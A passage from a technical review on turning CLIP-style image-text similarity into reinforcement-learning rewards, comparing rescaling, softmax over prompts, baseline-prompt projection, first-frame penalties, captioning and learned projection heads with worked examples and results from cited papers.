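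### No experiment on the gap alone

Searches found no experiment that varies only the modality gap while training an agent, and no training runs from 2025 or 2026 that use raw similarity as the reward. Recent methods modify the raw score before giving it to the agent. *Reward-Zero* (2026), for example, subtracts a baseline penalty and adds the result to a robot's hand-written reward. *MARVL* compared its agents with three earlier methods and with agents trained on only a success signal or on a hand-written reward, but not with agents trained on plain CLIP similarity. The 2023 humanoid study therefore remains the best direct evidence on raw scores.

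The simplest version of the missing experiment would shift every image embedding by the same vector without rescaling the results to length 1. This would only add a constant to the reward for a given prompt, so it could not change which policy is best when episodes have a fixed length. Comparing agents rewarded by models trained to have different gaps would not isolate the gap's effect either, because training changes other things too. For example, when Mager and colleagues nearly closed CLIP's gap by raising the temperature, retrieval got much worse.

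Luo and colleagues replace CLIP with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. They add noise to a camera frame and have the model predict that noise twice, once with the goal sentence and once without. The more the sentence changes the prediction, the higher the reward. This reward doesn't use cosine similarity between image and text embeddings, so the gap in CLIP's shared space doesn't directly affect it. They report that such rewards can outperform CLIP-based ones, but they changed the model and the formula together and added a second term that favours natural-looking behaviour, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gap.

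The humanoid study also cannot show how often agents trained on raw CLIP scores would learn to avoid finishing the task, because none of its episodes ended when the agent succeeded.

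## What does rescaling the score repair?

Researchers often process CLIP scores before using them as rewards. Multiplying the scores by a positive constant or adding a constant changes their scale or offset but not the order of the frames. Floors, ceilings and thresholds can discard information by giving frames with different scores the same reward. Comparing the goal's score with the scores of other sentences for the same frame can change the order, so that a frame ranks above one with a higher raw score.

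The table applies the methods that work on one score at a time to four invented frames.

| Processing | Frame A | Frame B | Frame C | Frame D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw score) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Multiply by 2.5 | 0.55 | 0.625 | 0.675 | 0.725 |
| Multiply by 50, subtract 10 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation | −1.45 | −0.29 | 0.48 | 1.26 |
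| Map 0.23 to 0 and 0.28 to 1, cut off the rest | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1 if above 0.26, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### Multiplying and adding

The multiplier of 2.5 comes from CLIPScore, a measure of how well a caption fits a picture. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) define the score in *CLIPScore* as 2.5 × max(x·g, 0). With CLIP ViT-B/32 they never saw a negative similarity, and most values lay between about 0 and 0.4, so the multiplier spreads them over roughly 0 to 1. Scores can still exceed 1, since a similarity of 0.5 would give 1.25.

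Hessel and colleagues tested CLIPScore mainly by checking whether it ranks captions as people do. On 17,000 expert judgements, its rank correlation was 51.2, where 100 is perfect agreement, compared with 50.1 for the best earlier measure. Rank correlation depends only on order, so any other positive multiplier in CLIPScore would have given the same 51.2.

The multiplier does matter in RefCLIPScore, a variant that also compares the caption with human-written captions of the same image. It takes the harmonic mean of CLIPScore and the highest text-to-text similarity. Because of the modality gap, two captions usually have a much higher similarity than a caption and its image, and the harmonic mean gives more weight to the smaller number. Suppose one caption has a similarity of 0.32 with the image and 0.70 with the closest human caption, and another has similarities of 0.28 and 0.90. Without the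 multiplier, the first caption scores higher, 0.44 to 0.43. With it, the second scores higher, 0.79 to 0.75. Rescaling can change a ranking when CLIPScore is combined with another measure.

Some papers apply the multiplier and others don't, so their scores look further apart than their results are. According to *Faster Diffusion* (2023), some papers on image generation report CLIPScores of about 0.75 and others about 0.3 for equivalent results. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) still uses the multiplier when evaluating descriptions of traffic scenes.

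Yu, Chung and colleagues (2022) used a larger multiplier in *Multimodal Knowledge Alignment with Reinforcement Learning*, which presents ESPER, a method for teaching a language model to write captions. The reward for a caption is 50 times its CLIP similarity to the image, minus 10. They chose these constants to give the reward a mean of roughly 0 and a variance of roughly 1 during training, which implies raw scores with a mean near 0.20 and a standard deviation near 0.02.

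Subtracting 10 from every caption's score doesn't change which caption is best. Multiplying the similarity by 50 can change it, because ESPER adds other rewards that keep the text fluent and discourage repetition. Without the factor of 50, a typical difference of 0.02 in CLIP similarity would probably have little effect on the total reward. The factor therefore determines how much lost fluency a better match can offset.

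ESPER is also an easier case than a camera agent because the image stays fixed while the model tries different captions, so the goal-independent term is the same for all of them. ESPER's captions scored 78.2 on CIDEr, a measure of overlap with human captions, against 63.6 for the best earlier method that also learned without matched pairs. This compares whole methods, so it does not show how much the rescaling helped.

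Running standardization replaces fixed constants with the mean and standard deviation of recent scores. It doesn't require knowing the score band in advance, but the reward for a given frame changes during training. If early scores have a mean of 0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.01, a frame scoring 0.25 earns +1. Once the agent has improved and the mean is 0.26, the same frame earns −1 if the standard deviation is unchanged. This matters most where success or failure ends the episode, because the agent may first gain by prolonging the episode and later by ending it.

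Standardization also magnifies any remaining variation. If an agent settles into a posture where the scores have a standard deviation of only 0.002, an irrelevant change in the picture that shifts the raw score by 0.004 shifts the standardized score by two points. A lower limit on the standard deviation would reduce this problem.

Chen and colleagues report that adding several rewards and then normalizing the total can give different outputs nearly identical training signals. GDPO avoids this by normalizing each reward before adding them.

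### Floors, ceilings and thresholds

Rescaling often comes with a cut-off. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) needed robot rewards between 0 and 1 because their learning algorithm starts from value estimates based on rewards of 0 and 1. One reward they tested, RoboCLIP, compares a video of the robot with a video of a successful demonstration. Its raw dot products have no upper limit and differed by up to a thousandfold between successful videos of the same task.

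For each task, the researchers cut three demonstrations into all possible 32-frame clips and scored every clip. They mapped the 5th percentile of these scores to 0 and the 95th to 1, and set anything outside that range to the nearer limit. They say this preserves RoboCLIP's ranking, which is true except that all clips below the 5th percentile tie at 0 and all clips above the 95th tie at 1.

After this rescaling, RoboCLIP still solved none of the four simulated tasks. The tasks were learnable, since agents trained with the true reward peaked at success rates of about 60 to 80 per cent. The result is only indirect evidence about text goals, because RoboCLIP compares two videos and the gap between images and text doesn't affect its reward.

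The choice of calibration clips can also cause problems. If the clips show successful behaviour, a beginner's scores may all fall below the lower limit and become 0. If they show a beginner, the upper limit may be so low that a near miss scores as high as reaching the goal.

A floor at 0 usually doesn't change CLIP scores. Chen and colleagues applied one to three CLIP-type rewards when fine-tuning an image generator, because their analysis requires nonnegative rewards. The lowest CLIPScore they report for any trained version of the generator was 0.26, without the multiplier of 2.5. They attribute this to image and text embeddings lying in separate cones, which concentrates the similarities "in a narrow positive band". The same floor could be harmful with SigLIP, where random pairs probably score around zero or just below it.

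The offset is not harmless in their method, which weights each image by its reward divided by the average reward. A score of 0.27 then counts only 1.08 times as much as one of 0.25. Subtracting 0.24 from both would raise the ratio to 3, whereas multiplying both by 50 would leave it at 1.08. Their measure of how sharply a reward separates the images it favours from the generator's ordinary output is, in its simplest form:

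D = log(1 + variance / mean²)

D is 0.012 when the scores have a mean of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.03. Lowering every score by 0.20 would raise D to 0.17. Chen and colleagues measured 0.016 for CLIPScore on images from the untrained generator. They attribute such low values to the generator's poor images, which all earn similar rewards, but based on the formula, the offset seems to contribute as well.

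A floor inside the band has a larger effect. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained MineCLIP, a version of CLIP for video, on 640,000 pairs of Minecraft clips and transcripts. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) uses MineCLIP's score as an extra reward. It averages the score over 50 steps, subtracts 21, replaces negative results with 0 and multiplies by 0.005. If MineCLIP multiplies similarities by 100 as CLIP does, the floor corresponds to a similarity of 0.21.

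The agent receives this reward only when the score reaches a new maximum for the episode, so it cannot collect the offset by standing still. Each new maximum earns the full reward, so passing through 22, 23, 24 and 25 earns 0.05 in total, while jumping straight to 25 earns only 0.02. Both amounts are small compared with the reward of 1 for obtaining the target item.

A threshold turns a score into a yes or no, and it works as well as the score ranks successes above failures. Fan and colleagues applied a threshold to MineCLIP's episode rewards to judge success, then compared the results with human judgements of 100 successful and 100 failed attempts at each of four tasks. The F1 score, which is 100 when no success is missed and no failure accepted, was between 97 and 100. With the original CLIP, it was 98 for finding an ocean but 49 for finding a nether portal, a gateway that exists only in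 Minecraft.

### A softmax over several sentences

CLIP's own training suggests a different treatment. The designer writes some alternative sentences, often called negative prompts, and scores the frame against all of them. The reward is the goal's share of the softmax:

p = exp(x·g/τ) / Σ_k exp(x·g_k/τ)

The sum in the softmax runs over the goal and the alternatives. Suppose the goal is "a humanoid robot kneeling", the only alternative is "a humanoid robot standing", and τ is 0.01. A half-hidden kneeling robot scores 0.27 for the goal and 0.25 for the alternative. The difference of 0.02 becomes 2 after division by τ, so p = 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. A standing robot in full view scores 0.28 for the goal and 0.29 for the alternative, which gives p = 1/(1 + e) = 0.27. The softmax therefore ranks the kneeling robot higher, even though its raw goal score is lower.

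The four-term expansion of the score explains the reversal. Two of its terms, m_I·m_T and x'·m_T, are the same for every sentence, so the softmax's numerator and each term of its denominator share the factor exp((m_I·m_T + x'·m_T)/τ), which cancels. This removes the goal-independent term, x'·m_T, however strongly it varies from frame to frame. With one alternative b, the softmax is an increasing function of x·(g − b), so it ranks frames by the same difference that baseline-prompt methods use.

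The term m_I·g' differs between sentences, so it does not cancel, and one sentence can have an advantage in every frame. Suppose the goal "kneeling" scores 0.22 in ordinary frames and 0.24 when the robot kneels, while "the lotus position" scores 0.26 in both. The goal's softmax share rises from 0.02 to 0.12 when the robot kneels, but it stays below a success threshold of 0.5. Subtracting each sentence's average score over ordinary frames before the softmax would remove this advantage.

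The cancellation also discards potentially useful evidence. A nearly black frame that scores 0.12 for kneeling and 0.10 for standing gets 0.88, the same as the frame with 0.27 and 0.25. An agent that can point its camera at a wall or block its own view might find such frames and earn a high reward from them.

The temperature τ sets how much of the narrow band of similarities the softmax stretches. With τ at 0.01 and two sentences equally similar to the image, adding 0.01 to the goal sentence's similarity raises its softmax share from 0.50 to 0.73. If the goal sentence already leads by 0.05, adding 0.02 raises its share only from 0.993 to 0.999. A softmax reward can therefore be steep near a tie and almost flat elsewhere, whereas a linear rescaling has the same slope everywhere.

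### Which sentences to compare with

Whatever the sentences in the set have in common cancels out, so the choice of alternatives determines what the agent is rewarded for. The next table uses invented scores for the goal "shear a sheep", with one alternative at a time and τ = 0.01.

| Frame | "Shear a sheep" | "Milk a cow" | "Hunt a sheep" | Share against "milk a cow" | Share against "hunt a sheep" |
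|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shearing a sheep | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.999 | 0.88 |
| Standing beside a sheep | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.993 | 0.50 |
| Empty field | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the alternative is about a cow, seeing a sheep is enough for nearly the full reward. An alternative about hunting a sheep removes the sheep's effect on the reward, so that only the shearing counts, but this works only if the encoder can tell shearing from hunting. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (2023) reports that a MineCLIP-type model gives similarly high scores whenever the target creature or object is in view, whatever the agent is doing. With such a model, the sheep alternative would produce a reward close to chance in both frames.

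The goal's share also depends on the number of alternatives. If the goal scores 0.27 and each alternative 0.25, the share is 0.88 against one alternative and 0.42 against ten, so a threshold chosen for one set may be wrong for another. An alternative that means nearly the same as the goal, such as "a humanoid robot on its knees", would keep the share near or below one half even when the robot kneels perfectly.

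### What agents learned from softmax rewards

*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) combined a softmax with a threshold. The softmax compared the goal with other goals from the same environment, which were drawn at random and then kept fixed so that a frame's reward would not change during training. The agent received a reward of 1 and the episode ended when the goal's softmax probability passed the threshold. Otherwise the reward was 0.

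Giving a reward of 0 at every step below the threshold removes the agent's incentive to avoid finishing. In the earlier 100-step example, an agent that reaches the goal at step 50 would receive 1, and one that idles or falls over would receive 0. However, the agent loses guidance along the way, because a frame just below the threshold gets the same reward as one far from the goal.

The researchers tested the reward in Playhouse, a simulated home where the agent finds, lifts and moves objects, and on an emulated Android phone, where it opens apps. They used ready-made CLIP models, and the agents never saw the true reward during training. As the CLIP-based reward rose, the true reward on held-out test goals also rose, but it stayed lower. Within the training budget, the researchers never saw the true reward fall while the CLIP-based reward kept rising.

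These agents learned from a very imprecise signal. On recorded Playhouse attempts, the plotted precision (the share of rewarded frames that showed the goal) reached only about 0.3, and recall (the share of goal frames that earned a reward) reached about 0.25. Larger models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, did better on both measures and produced better agents. The wording "Screenshot of [the app] on Android" worked better than "Open [the app]", probably because captions describe pictures and seldom give commands.

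Baumli and colleagues did not train an agent on the raw cosine similarity, so their results show that a softmax with a threshold can work but not how much it adds. The best comparison with and without a processing step comes from MineCLIP, and it concerns a subtraction made after the softmax. Fan and colleagues used the reward

r = max(P − 1/N, 0)

where P is the goal's softmax share and N the number of sentences, so that 1/N is the share expected from guessing. With four sentences, a share of 0.88 earns 0.63 and a share of 0.20 earns 0. They compared this with paying P itself and with paying the change in P since the previous step. In all three cases, the agent also received a reward for actual success. The table gives success rates over three training runs, with 200 test episodes each, and adds agents that received the success reward alone.

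| Task | P minus chance, floor at 0 | P itself | Change in P | Success reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 8.6% | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1% | 0.8% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The effect on hunting cows is too large to be chance, though milking varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 37 points. Fan and colleagues justify the formula as a way to ignore uncertain estimates below the level of guessing. The offset could also explain the effect, because an agent that has no idea what to do still receives about 0.25 per step from P with four sentences, for a discounted total of up to 25 at their discount factor of 0.99. In the sheep-hunting task, killing any animal ends the episode and stops this reward. The comparison changes the constant and the floor together, so it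 cannot separate the two explanations.

Rewarding the change in P worked badly for animals, which run in and out of view, but Fan and colleagues preferred it for stationary targets. When they used P itself as the reward for finding a portal, agents could learn to stare at the portal from a distance, because every step of staring earned the same reward. Staring earns no reward when the reward is the change in P.

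*FOUNDER* (2025), a later method for training agents in Minecraft and other environments, uses the same subtraction formula in one of its baselines.

None of this processing compensates for an encoder that does not recognise the scene. When Fan and colleagues replaced MineCLIP with OpenAI's original CLIP, the agents failed completely on all eight tasks with a known success condition. Agents with only the success reward killed a spider in 47.8 per cent of episodes, so the CLIP reward made agents worse at that task. Fan and colleagues suspect that Minecraft's blocky creatures look too unlike real ones for CLIP to recognise.

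## What does comparing with a baseline prompt or image repair?

A softmax over several prompts can change which frame scores highest, because it cancels anything that raises a frame's score equally for every prompt. Researchers have also compared the goal with a single reference, either a baseline prompt that describes the scene without the goal or an image of the starting state. This can correct the order of the frames, but the range of scores stays narrow, and the result depends heavily on the reference.

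### Projecting onto the line between two sentences

Rocamonde and colleagues proposed the baseline prompt together with the raw reward and named the method goal-baseline regularization. For the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling", the baseline is "a humanoid robot". Let g and b be the embeddings of the two sentences, x the embedding of the frame, and L the line through the points g and b. The reward is:

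R = 1 − ½ |α proj_L(x) + (1 − α)x − g|²

proj_L(x) is the point on the line closest to x, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the method moves x towards that point. At α = 0, x does not move, and since |x − g|² = 2 − 2x·g, the reward is the raw score x·g.

The paper calls L "the line spanned by b and g". This phrase could also describe the plane containing both vectors and the origin, but L must be the line through b and g, because the paper adds that at α = 1 the projection removes everything perpendicular to g − b. Projecting onto the plane would not do that.

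Every point on the line has the form b + t(g − b), with t = 0 at the baseline and t = 1 at the goal. For the point closest to x:

t = (x − b)·(g − b) / |g − b|² = ½ + (x·g − x·b) / |g − b|²

A frame that is equally similar to both sentences therefore lands halfway between them. Let x⊥ be the part of x off the line, x − proj_L(x). It is at right angles to the line, so Pythagoras' theorem gives:

R = 1 − ½[(1 − t)²|g − b|² + (1 − α)²|x⊥|²]

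At α = 1 the last term disappears, and the frame affects the reward only through x·g − x·b, the difference between its two scores. Adding the same vector to every image embedding then changes every t by the same amount, which is zero if the vector is perpendicular to the line.

Suppose the two sentences have a similarity of 0.85, so |g − b|² is 0.30. An image of a half-hidden kneeling robot scores 0.27 on the goal and 0.25 on the baseline, and an image of a standing robot in full view scores 0.28 and 0.29. This gives t = 0.567 for the kneeling robot and 0.467 for the standing one.

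| α | Kneeling, half hidden | Standing, in full view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw score) | 0.270 | 0.280 |
| 0.2 | 0.523 | 0.524 |
| 0.5 | 0.796 | 0.788 |
| 1 | 0.972 | 0.957 |

The raw score ranks the standing robot above the kneeling one, and the full projection reverses that order. The modality gap is mostly perpendicular to the line. For the kneeling frame, |x⊥|² is 1.40 out of a total squared distance to the goal sentence of 1.46.

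The formula is easier to interpret in terms of the average of the two scores, s, and their difference, d = x·g − x·b:

R = constant + d/2 + (1 − α)²s − [1 − (1 − α)²] d²/(2|g − b|²)

The last term is tiny for typical differences. Raising α leaves the weight on the difference at ½ and shrinks the weight on the average, which contains the goal-independent term. At α = 0.5, the average has a quarter of its original weight. In the example, the two frames switch order at an α of about 0.23.

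The projection does not widen the band. At α = 1 the two frames differ by only 0.015, so an agent with a fixed entropy weight or a second reward would still need a larger reward scale. The projection also raises the offset from about 0.27 to about 0.96. If success ends a 100-step episode at step 50, the agent loses about 48 points of future reward, compared with about 13.5 under the raw score. This gives a designer more reason to subtract a constant.

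The reward can also fall as the match improves, because it peaks at t = 1. If the goal and baseline sentences have a similarity of 0.96, t reaches 1 when the goal leads the baseline by 0.04. A frame with a lead of 0.06 then gets no more reward than one with a lead of 0.02. This could happen with two nearly identical sentences, but it is unlikely with a similarity of 0.85, where the reward peaks at a lead of 0.15.

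### Better distances, but not better agents

Rocamonde and colleagues measured the EPIC distance between the projected reward and human labels for kneeling, using four CLIP models and a range of α. The distances were between roughly 0.3 and 0.7, where 0.71 means no correlation with the labels. The projection reduced the distance for all four models, and most for the smaller ones. Intermediate values of α were mostly better than 0 or 1. This fits the formula, since a partial projection reduces the goal-independent term without discarding all the information the average contains about the frame. The researchers chose not to fix α at 1 for a similar reason, since the direction from baseline to goal may not capture everything relevant.

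Rocamonde and colleagues used α = 0 in their main humanoid runs, so the agents learned the five poses without the projection. They tried the projection separately on the three failed poses, with α at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.2 the agents did about as well as without it, and at higher values they did worse. The researchers suggest that the projection may help large models less, or that the improvement in the reward was too small to show up in the agents' behaviour. They don't describe training agents with the projection on the smaller models, where the distances improved most.

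The baseline sentence may also have been a poor choice for these poses. The team used "a humanoid robot" for all eight without trying alternatives. The goal "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed" adds both standing and crossed arms to that baseline, so the difference still rewards standing. The invented scores below compare this baseline with a more specific one.

| Frame | Goal | "A humanoid robot" | "A humanoid robot standing up" | Lead over general baseline | Lead over specific baseline |
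|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying down | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.23 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Standing, arms at sides | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Standing, arms crossed | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.28 − 0.01 = 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

With the general baseline, standing up earns 0.04 of the available 0.05. The specific baseline isolates the arms but does not reward a robot on the floor for getting up.

In the simpler tasks, the projection had little effect on CartPole, but it made the reward in MountainCar with realistic textures follow the slope of the hill more closely. Lindner and colleagues describe the projection as a way to make the reward smoother. Agents succeeded at most values of α in both tasks, so these runs do not show that the projection was necessary.

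*FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested the projection as the only reward on ten tasks for a simulated robot arm. Neither these agents nor agents trained on the raw score solved any of the tasks, so the test cannot show which reward was better.

### An opposite instead of a neutral sentence

The baseline can also describe what the agent should avoid. *DriveMind* (2025), which presents a method for self-driving cars, warns that without negative goals the projected reward may favour ambiguous or unsafe states that partly match the target.

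*VLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) rewards a simulated car for similarity to a positive prompt and penalises it for similarity to a negative one, with equal weights. The equal weights cancel the goal-independent term completely, as the full projection does. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would leave 0.4 of it in the reward. In the CARLA driving simulator, the method had 10.5 per cent fewer collisions and a 104.6 per cent higher route completion rate than the best earlier methods. The full reward also uses the car's speed and heading, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the two prompts.

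*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) uses the positive score to add a bonus to the task reward and the average negative score to adjust a penalty, so both scores keep their goal-independent term. A separate factor between 0 and 1 scales the bonus. The term cancels in this factor because it is computed from the difference between the scores. The method also converts each similarity u to (u + 1)/2, which halves the differences between frames. For example, a range from 0.20 to 0.30 becomes 0.60 to 0.65.

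### Subtracting the first frame

A picture of the starting state needs no second sentence. *Reward-Zero* scores a frame as follows, where x₀ is the embedding of the first frame of the episode:

Φ = 0.7 x·g − 0.3 x·x₀

The first term rewards similarity to the goal sentence, and the second penalises similarity to the start. The goal term has more than twice the weight, but it affects the reward more than twice as much only if both similarities vary over similar ranges.

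The modality gap makes image-image similarities much higher than image-text ones, which only changes the offset. The problem is that they also differ in spread. The similarity to the first frame starts at exactly 1 and can fall a long way when something large moves, while the similarity to a sentence stays within a few hundredths. The invented scores below are for the goal "the drawer is open".

| Frame | x·g | x·x₀ | Φ with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Φ with weights 0.94 and 0.06 |
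|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.22 | 1.00 | −0.146 | 0.147 |
| Drawer open | 0.24 | 0.95 | −0.117 | 0.169 |
| Robot arm blocks the camera | 0.21 | 0.80 | −0.093 | 0.149 |

With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the blocked camera gets the highest score. The similarity to the goal varies by 0.03, which changes the score by 0.021, while the similarity to the start varies by 0.20, which changes it by 0.06. The goal's weight would have to be about 0.94 to give it 70 per cent of the influence. That weight depends on how much each similarity varies, so a designer would have to measure the variation in each environment.

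Researchers face the same difficulty when they add image-image and image-text similarities to classify pictures from a few labelled examples. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (Herzog and Wang, 2026) reviews their methods and reports that normalising the similarities to equal mean and variance has helped detect objects from a few examples.

Training never compares two images, and *Cross the Gap* (2025) argues that CLIP's image-image similarities are poorly calibrated as a result. Herzog and Wang reply that an image's similarities to enough texts determine its position. If X_T holds the embeddings of as many texts as there are dimensions, and S holds the similarities of those texts to the images, then the image embeddings are X_T⁻¹S, and every image-image similarity follows from them. This requires the text embeddings to be linearly independent. Real text embeddings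 are concentrated in a cone, so small errors in S could produce large errors in the recovered positions.

In Herzog and Wang's experiment with photos of cats and dogs, CLIP's retrieval score for finding one animal was 99.3 out of 100 when the query was a sentence and 87.1 when it was a photo. Two versions of DINO, an image encoder trained without text, scored even lower with photos, at 81.8 and 84.3. Herzog and Wang conclude that the photo query is ambiguous, because two photos can resemble each other in background or style as well as in the animal. A first frame used as a baseline has the same ambiguity. Any visible change lowers x·x₀, including changes unrelated to the goal.

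Directional similarity avoids adding the two kinds of score. *Constrained Look-ahead Guidance for Interference-Aware Flow Editing* (2026), a method for editing images, lists it as one of three possible CLIP rewards. It compares the change in the image with the change in the text:

cos(x − x₀, g − b)

Cui and colleagues compared changes in the same way with goal images, so any vector shared by all images or by all texts again cancels. The numerator of the cosine expands to (x·g − x·b) − (x₀·g − x₀·b), which is the goal's current lead over the baseline minus its lead at the start. The starting lead is constant within an episode, so the numerator alone would rank the frames exactly as the current lead does.

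Dividing by the length of x − x₀ can change that order, because this length varies from frame to frame. Suppose |g − b| is 0.55. One frame has a similarity of 0.98 to the start, and its lead has grown by 0.002. Another has a similarity of 0.90 to the start, and its lead has grown by 0.004. The cosines are 0.018 and 0.016, so the frame with half the progress scores higher. For frames almost identical to the start, the numerator and denominator are both close to 0, so the result is mostly noise.

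### Turning the picture into words

Another way to avoid the gap is to describe the image in a sentence and compare that sentence with the goal. Both embeddings then come from a text encoder, so computing the score doesn't require comparing an image with text.

*Reward-Zero* tests this against its own formula. In the captioning version, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images, describes each frame. MiniLM, a small text encoder, then embeds the description and the goal, and their cosine similarity is the score. The test used six successful episodes of five simulated robot tasks, such as opening a drawer and stacking cubes. Each episode supplied four frames, from start to completion, giving 18 steps from one frame to the next. A method passed a step if its score rose by more than 0.001.

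| Method | Steps forward detected | Jumps from start to finish detected | Episodes in perfect order | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption, told the goal | 12 of 18 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | about 2 s |
| Caption, not told the goal | 12 of 18 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | about 2 s |
| Caption, completed actions only | 0 of 18 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | about 2 s |
| CLIP score minus first-frame penalty | 13 of 18 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | about 5 ms |

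A lead of one step in 18 is weak evidence of which method is more accurate. The zeros occurred because the third prompt allowed the captioner to answer "No actions completed", and the captioner gave that answer for every frame.

The penalty alone may also be enough to pass the test. If the finished state has a similarity of 0.95 to the start, the penalty raises the score by 0.015, fifteen times the required amount. The jump would then count as detected even with an unrelated sentence, unless the similarity to that sentence fell by about 0.02. *Reward-Zero* doesn't report results without the penalty, so the share of the 13 steps that came from the goal sentence is unknown. The test also contains no failed attempts, in which a robot changes the scene without making progress. The paper accepts weaker rewards for moving backwards, arguing that episodes always move forward, but an untrained agent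 often fails to.

Captions introduce their own errors. The captioner described a peg as partly inserted when it was still lying on the table. When the goal was an instruction, such as "open the drawer", it tended to repeat the goal even before the robot had started, so the researchers phrased goals as finished states instead. MiniLM gave similar embeddings to captions with different meanings. CLIP also had trouble with the peg, which was about 7 pixels long in the resized image, smaller than one of the 32-pixel patches that ViT-B/32 processes as a unit.

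Speed may determine the choice in practice. The humanoid runs used 10 million training steps. Scoring every step would take about 14 hours at 5 milliseconds per frame and about 231 days at 2 seconds per frame. A designer could caption only some of the frames, but the agent would then get feedback less often.

Settings for one kind of score do not carry over to the other. *Reward-Zero* adds a bonus near completion, which depends on the score Φ through this function:

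1 / (1 + exp(−10(Φ − 0.7)))

Two sentences can easily have a similarity of 0.7, but the CLIP version of Φ cannot get near that, because it multiplies a similarity that is usually below 0.35 by 0.7 and then subtracts the penalty. At the open drawer's −0.117, the function gives about 0.0003, so the bonus would almost never take effect. The training runs used a different bonus weight from the one listed with these defaults, so their threshold may also have been different.

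In those runs, the researchers added the score to a hand-written reward. On a task where a four-legged robot walks to a target, the agent learned faster and succeeded more often than with the hand-written reward alone. Since that reward already described the task, the result does not show that the sentence and first frame could replace it.

### Learning the correction from successes and failures

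Fu and colleagues change the score by training on the agent's own attempts. They call raw similarity rewards "fuzzy", meaning they capture the general scene but get details wrong. An agent trained only on similarity to "open a door with a revolving joint" moved its gripper to where it would be once the door was open, without touching the handle. On a window task, the gripper moved close to the window but again missed the handle.

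They start with LIV, a CLIP-style model designed for robot control. They leave its encoders unchanged and add a small trainable network, called a projection head, after each one. The reward is the cosine similarity between the outputs of the two heads. They add it, with a weight of 0.05, to a task reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

The heads learn from pairs of frames. If o⁺ should score higher than o⁻, the loss for the pair is:

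max(0, r(o⁻) − r(o⁺) + 0.1)

The loss compares pairs of frames and is 0 once the better frame scores at least 0.1 higher. In one set of pairs, the better frame comes from a successful attempt and the worse one from a failure. In the other, both come from the same successful attempt, and the later frame should score higher. The loss depends only on score differences, so it corrects the ranking but does not constrain the offset. The corrected score rose as an expert's run approached the goal, but it did not reach 1.

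Until the agent has a successful attempt, the method takes two frames from failed attempts and gives a higher rank to the one closer to a goal picture, measured by the distance between the original image embeddings. It thus uses an image-image comparison to supervise an image-text score without adding the two. A second agent, trained only on the task reward, takes turns controlling the robot to help it escape from states where a misleading similarity reward has trapped it.

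Fu and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks from Meta-world, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, with five training runs each.

| Reward and method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw similarity only | 0% |
| Goal-baseline projection only | 0% |
| Task reward only | 37% |
| Task reward and raw similarity | 28% |
| The same, with the second agent | 54% |
| The same, with trained heads as well | 70% |
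| The same, with the goal picture as well | 76% |

Raw similarity from LIV made agents worse than the task reward alone. The second agent added 26 points, and the trained heads and goal picture added another 22, so about half of the improvement came from better exploration. With the original CLIP instead of LIV, agents averaged 38 per cent with raw similarity and 70 per cent with the full method. The gains were smaller when the target position changed between attempts. Agents then averaged 49.8 per cent with the task reward, 57.4 with the second agent and 64.6 with the full method. No method taught agents to insert a peg or to pick up a puck and place it, both of which require several steps.

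It is unclear how much the sentence contributes after this training. Each agent learns one task with one sentence, so the text head always receives the same input and produces a single vector. The reward is in effect a learned score for image embeddings. A version without the pretrained embeddings still did better than the task reward alone, although worse than the full method. However, replacing the instruction with the word "None" usually made learning worse on the two tasks tested, and a more detailed instruction could speed up learning.

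### What each repair needs

Each method asks the designer for something besides the goal sentence.

| Repair | Additional requirement | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline prompt | A sentence true of ordinary states, and a value for α | The reward pays for anything the baseline omits, such as standing |
| Negative prompt | A description of what to avoid | The agent avoids only the failures it describes |
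| First-frame penalty | A start that looks unlike the goal, a steady camera, and weights fitted to both score ranges | Any visible change earns reward |
| Directional similarity | A baseline prompt and a starting picture | Tiny changes get unreliable scores |
| Captions | A captioning model and more computing time | The captioner reports progress that did not happen |
| Trained heads | A success signal, a second agent and, optionally, a goal picture | The heads have no successes to learn from at first |

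The sentence also doesn't determine α or the weights. Rocamonde and colleagues needed human labels to measure which α gave the best match.

The trained heads have the strongest results, but they need a signal that marks when the agent has succeeded. A simulator can supply one for a closed drawer but not for the lotus position, and the goal was written as a sentence because that signal was missing. *Preference VLM* (2025) also finds the raw similarity too coarse for robot manipulation and fine-tunes the model with human feedback instead. That could work for a pose, but it would again require some human judgements.

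## Does closing the gap in the embeddings give better scores?

A baseline prompt or image changes the reward formula but not CLIP's embeddings. Researchers have also tried to close the modality gap itself, either by moving a trained model's embeddings or by training with a different loss. When episodes have a fixed length, closing the gap can help a text-goal reward only if it changes the differences between frames' scores for the same sentence. For the simplest methods, algebra is enough to determine whether it does.

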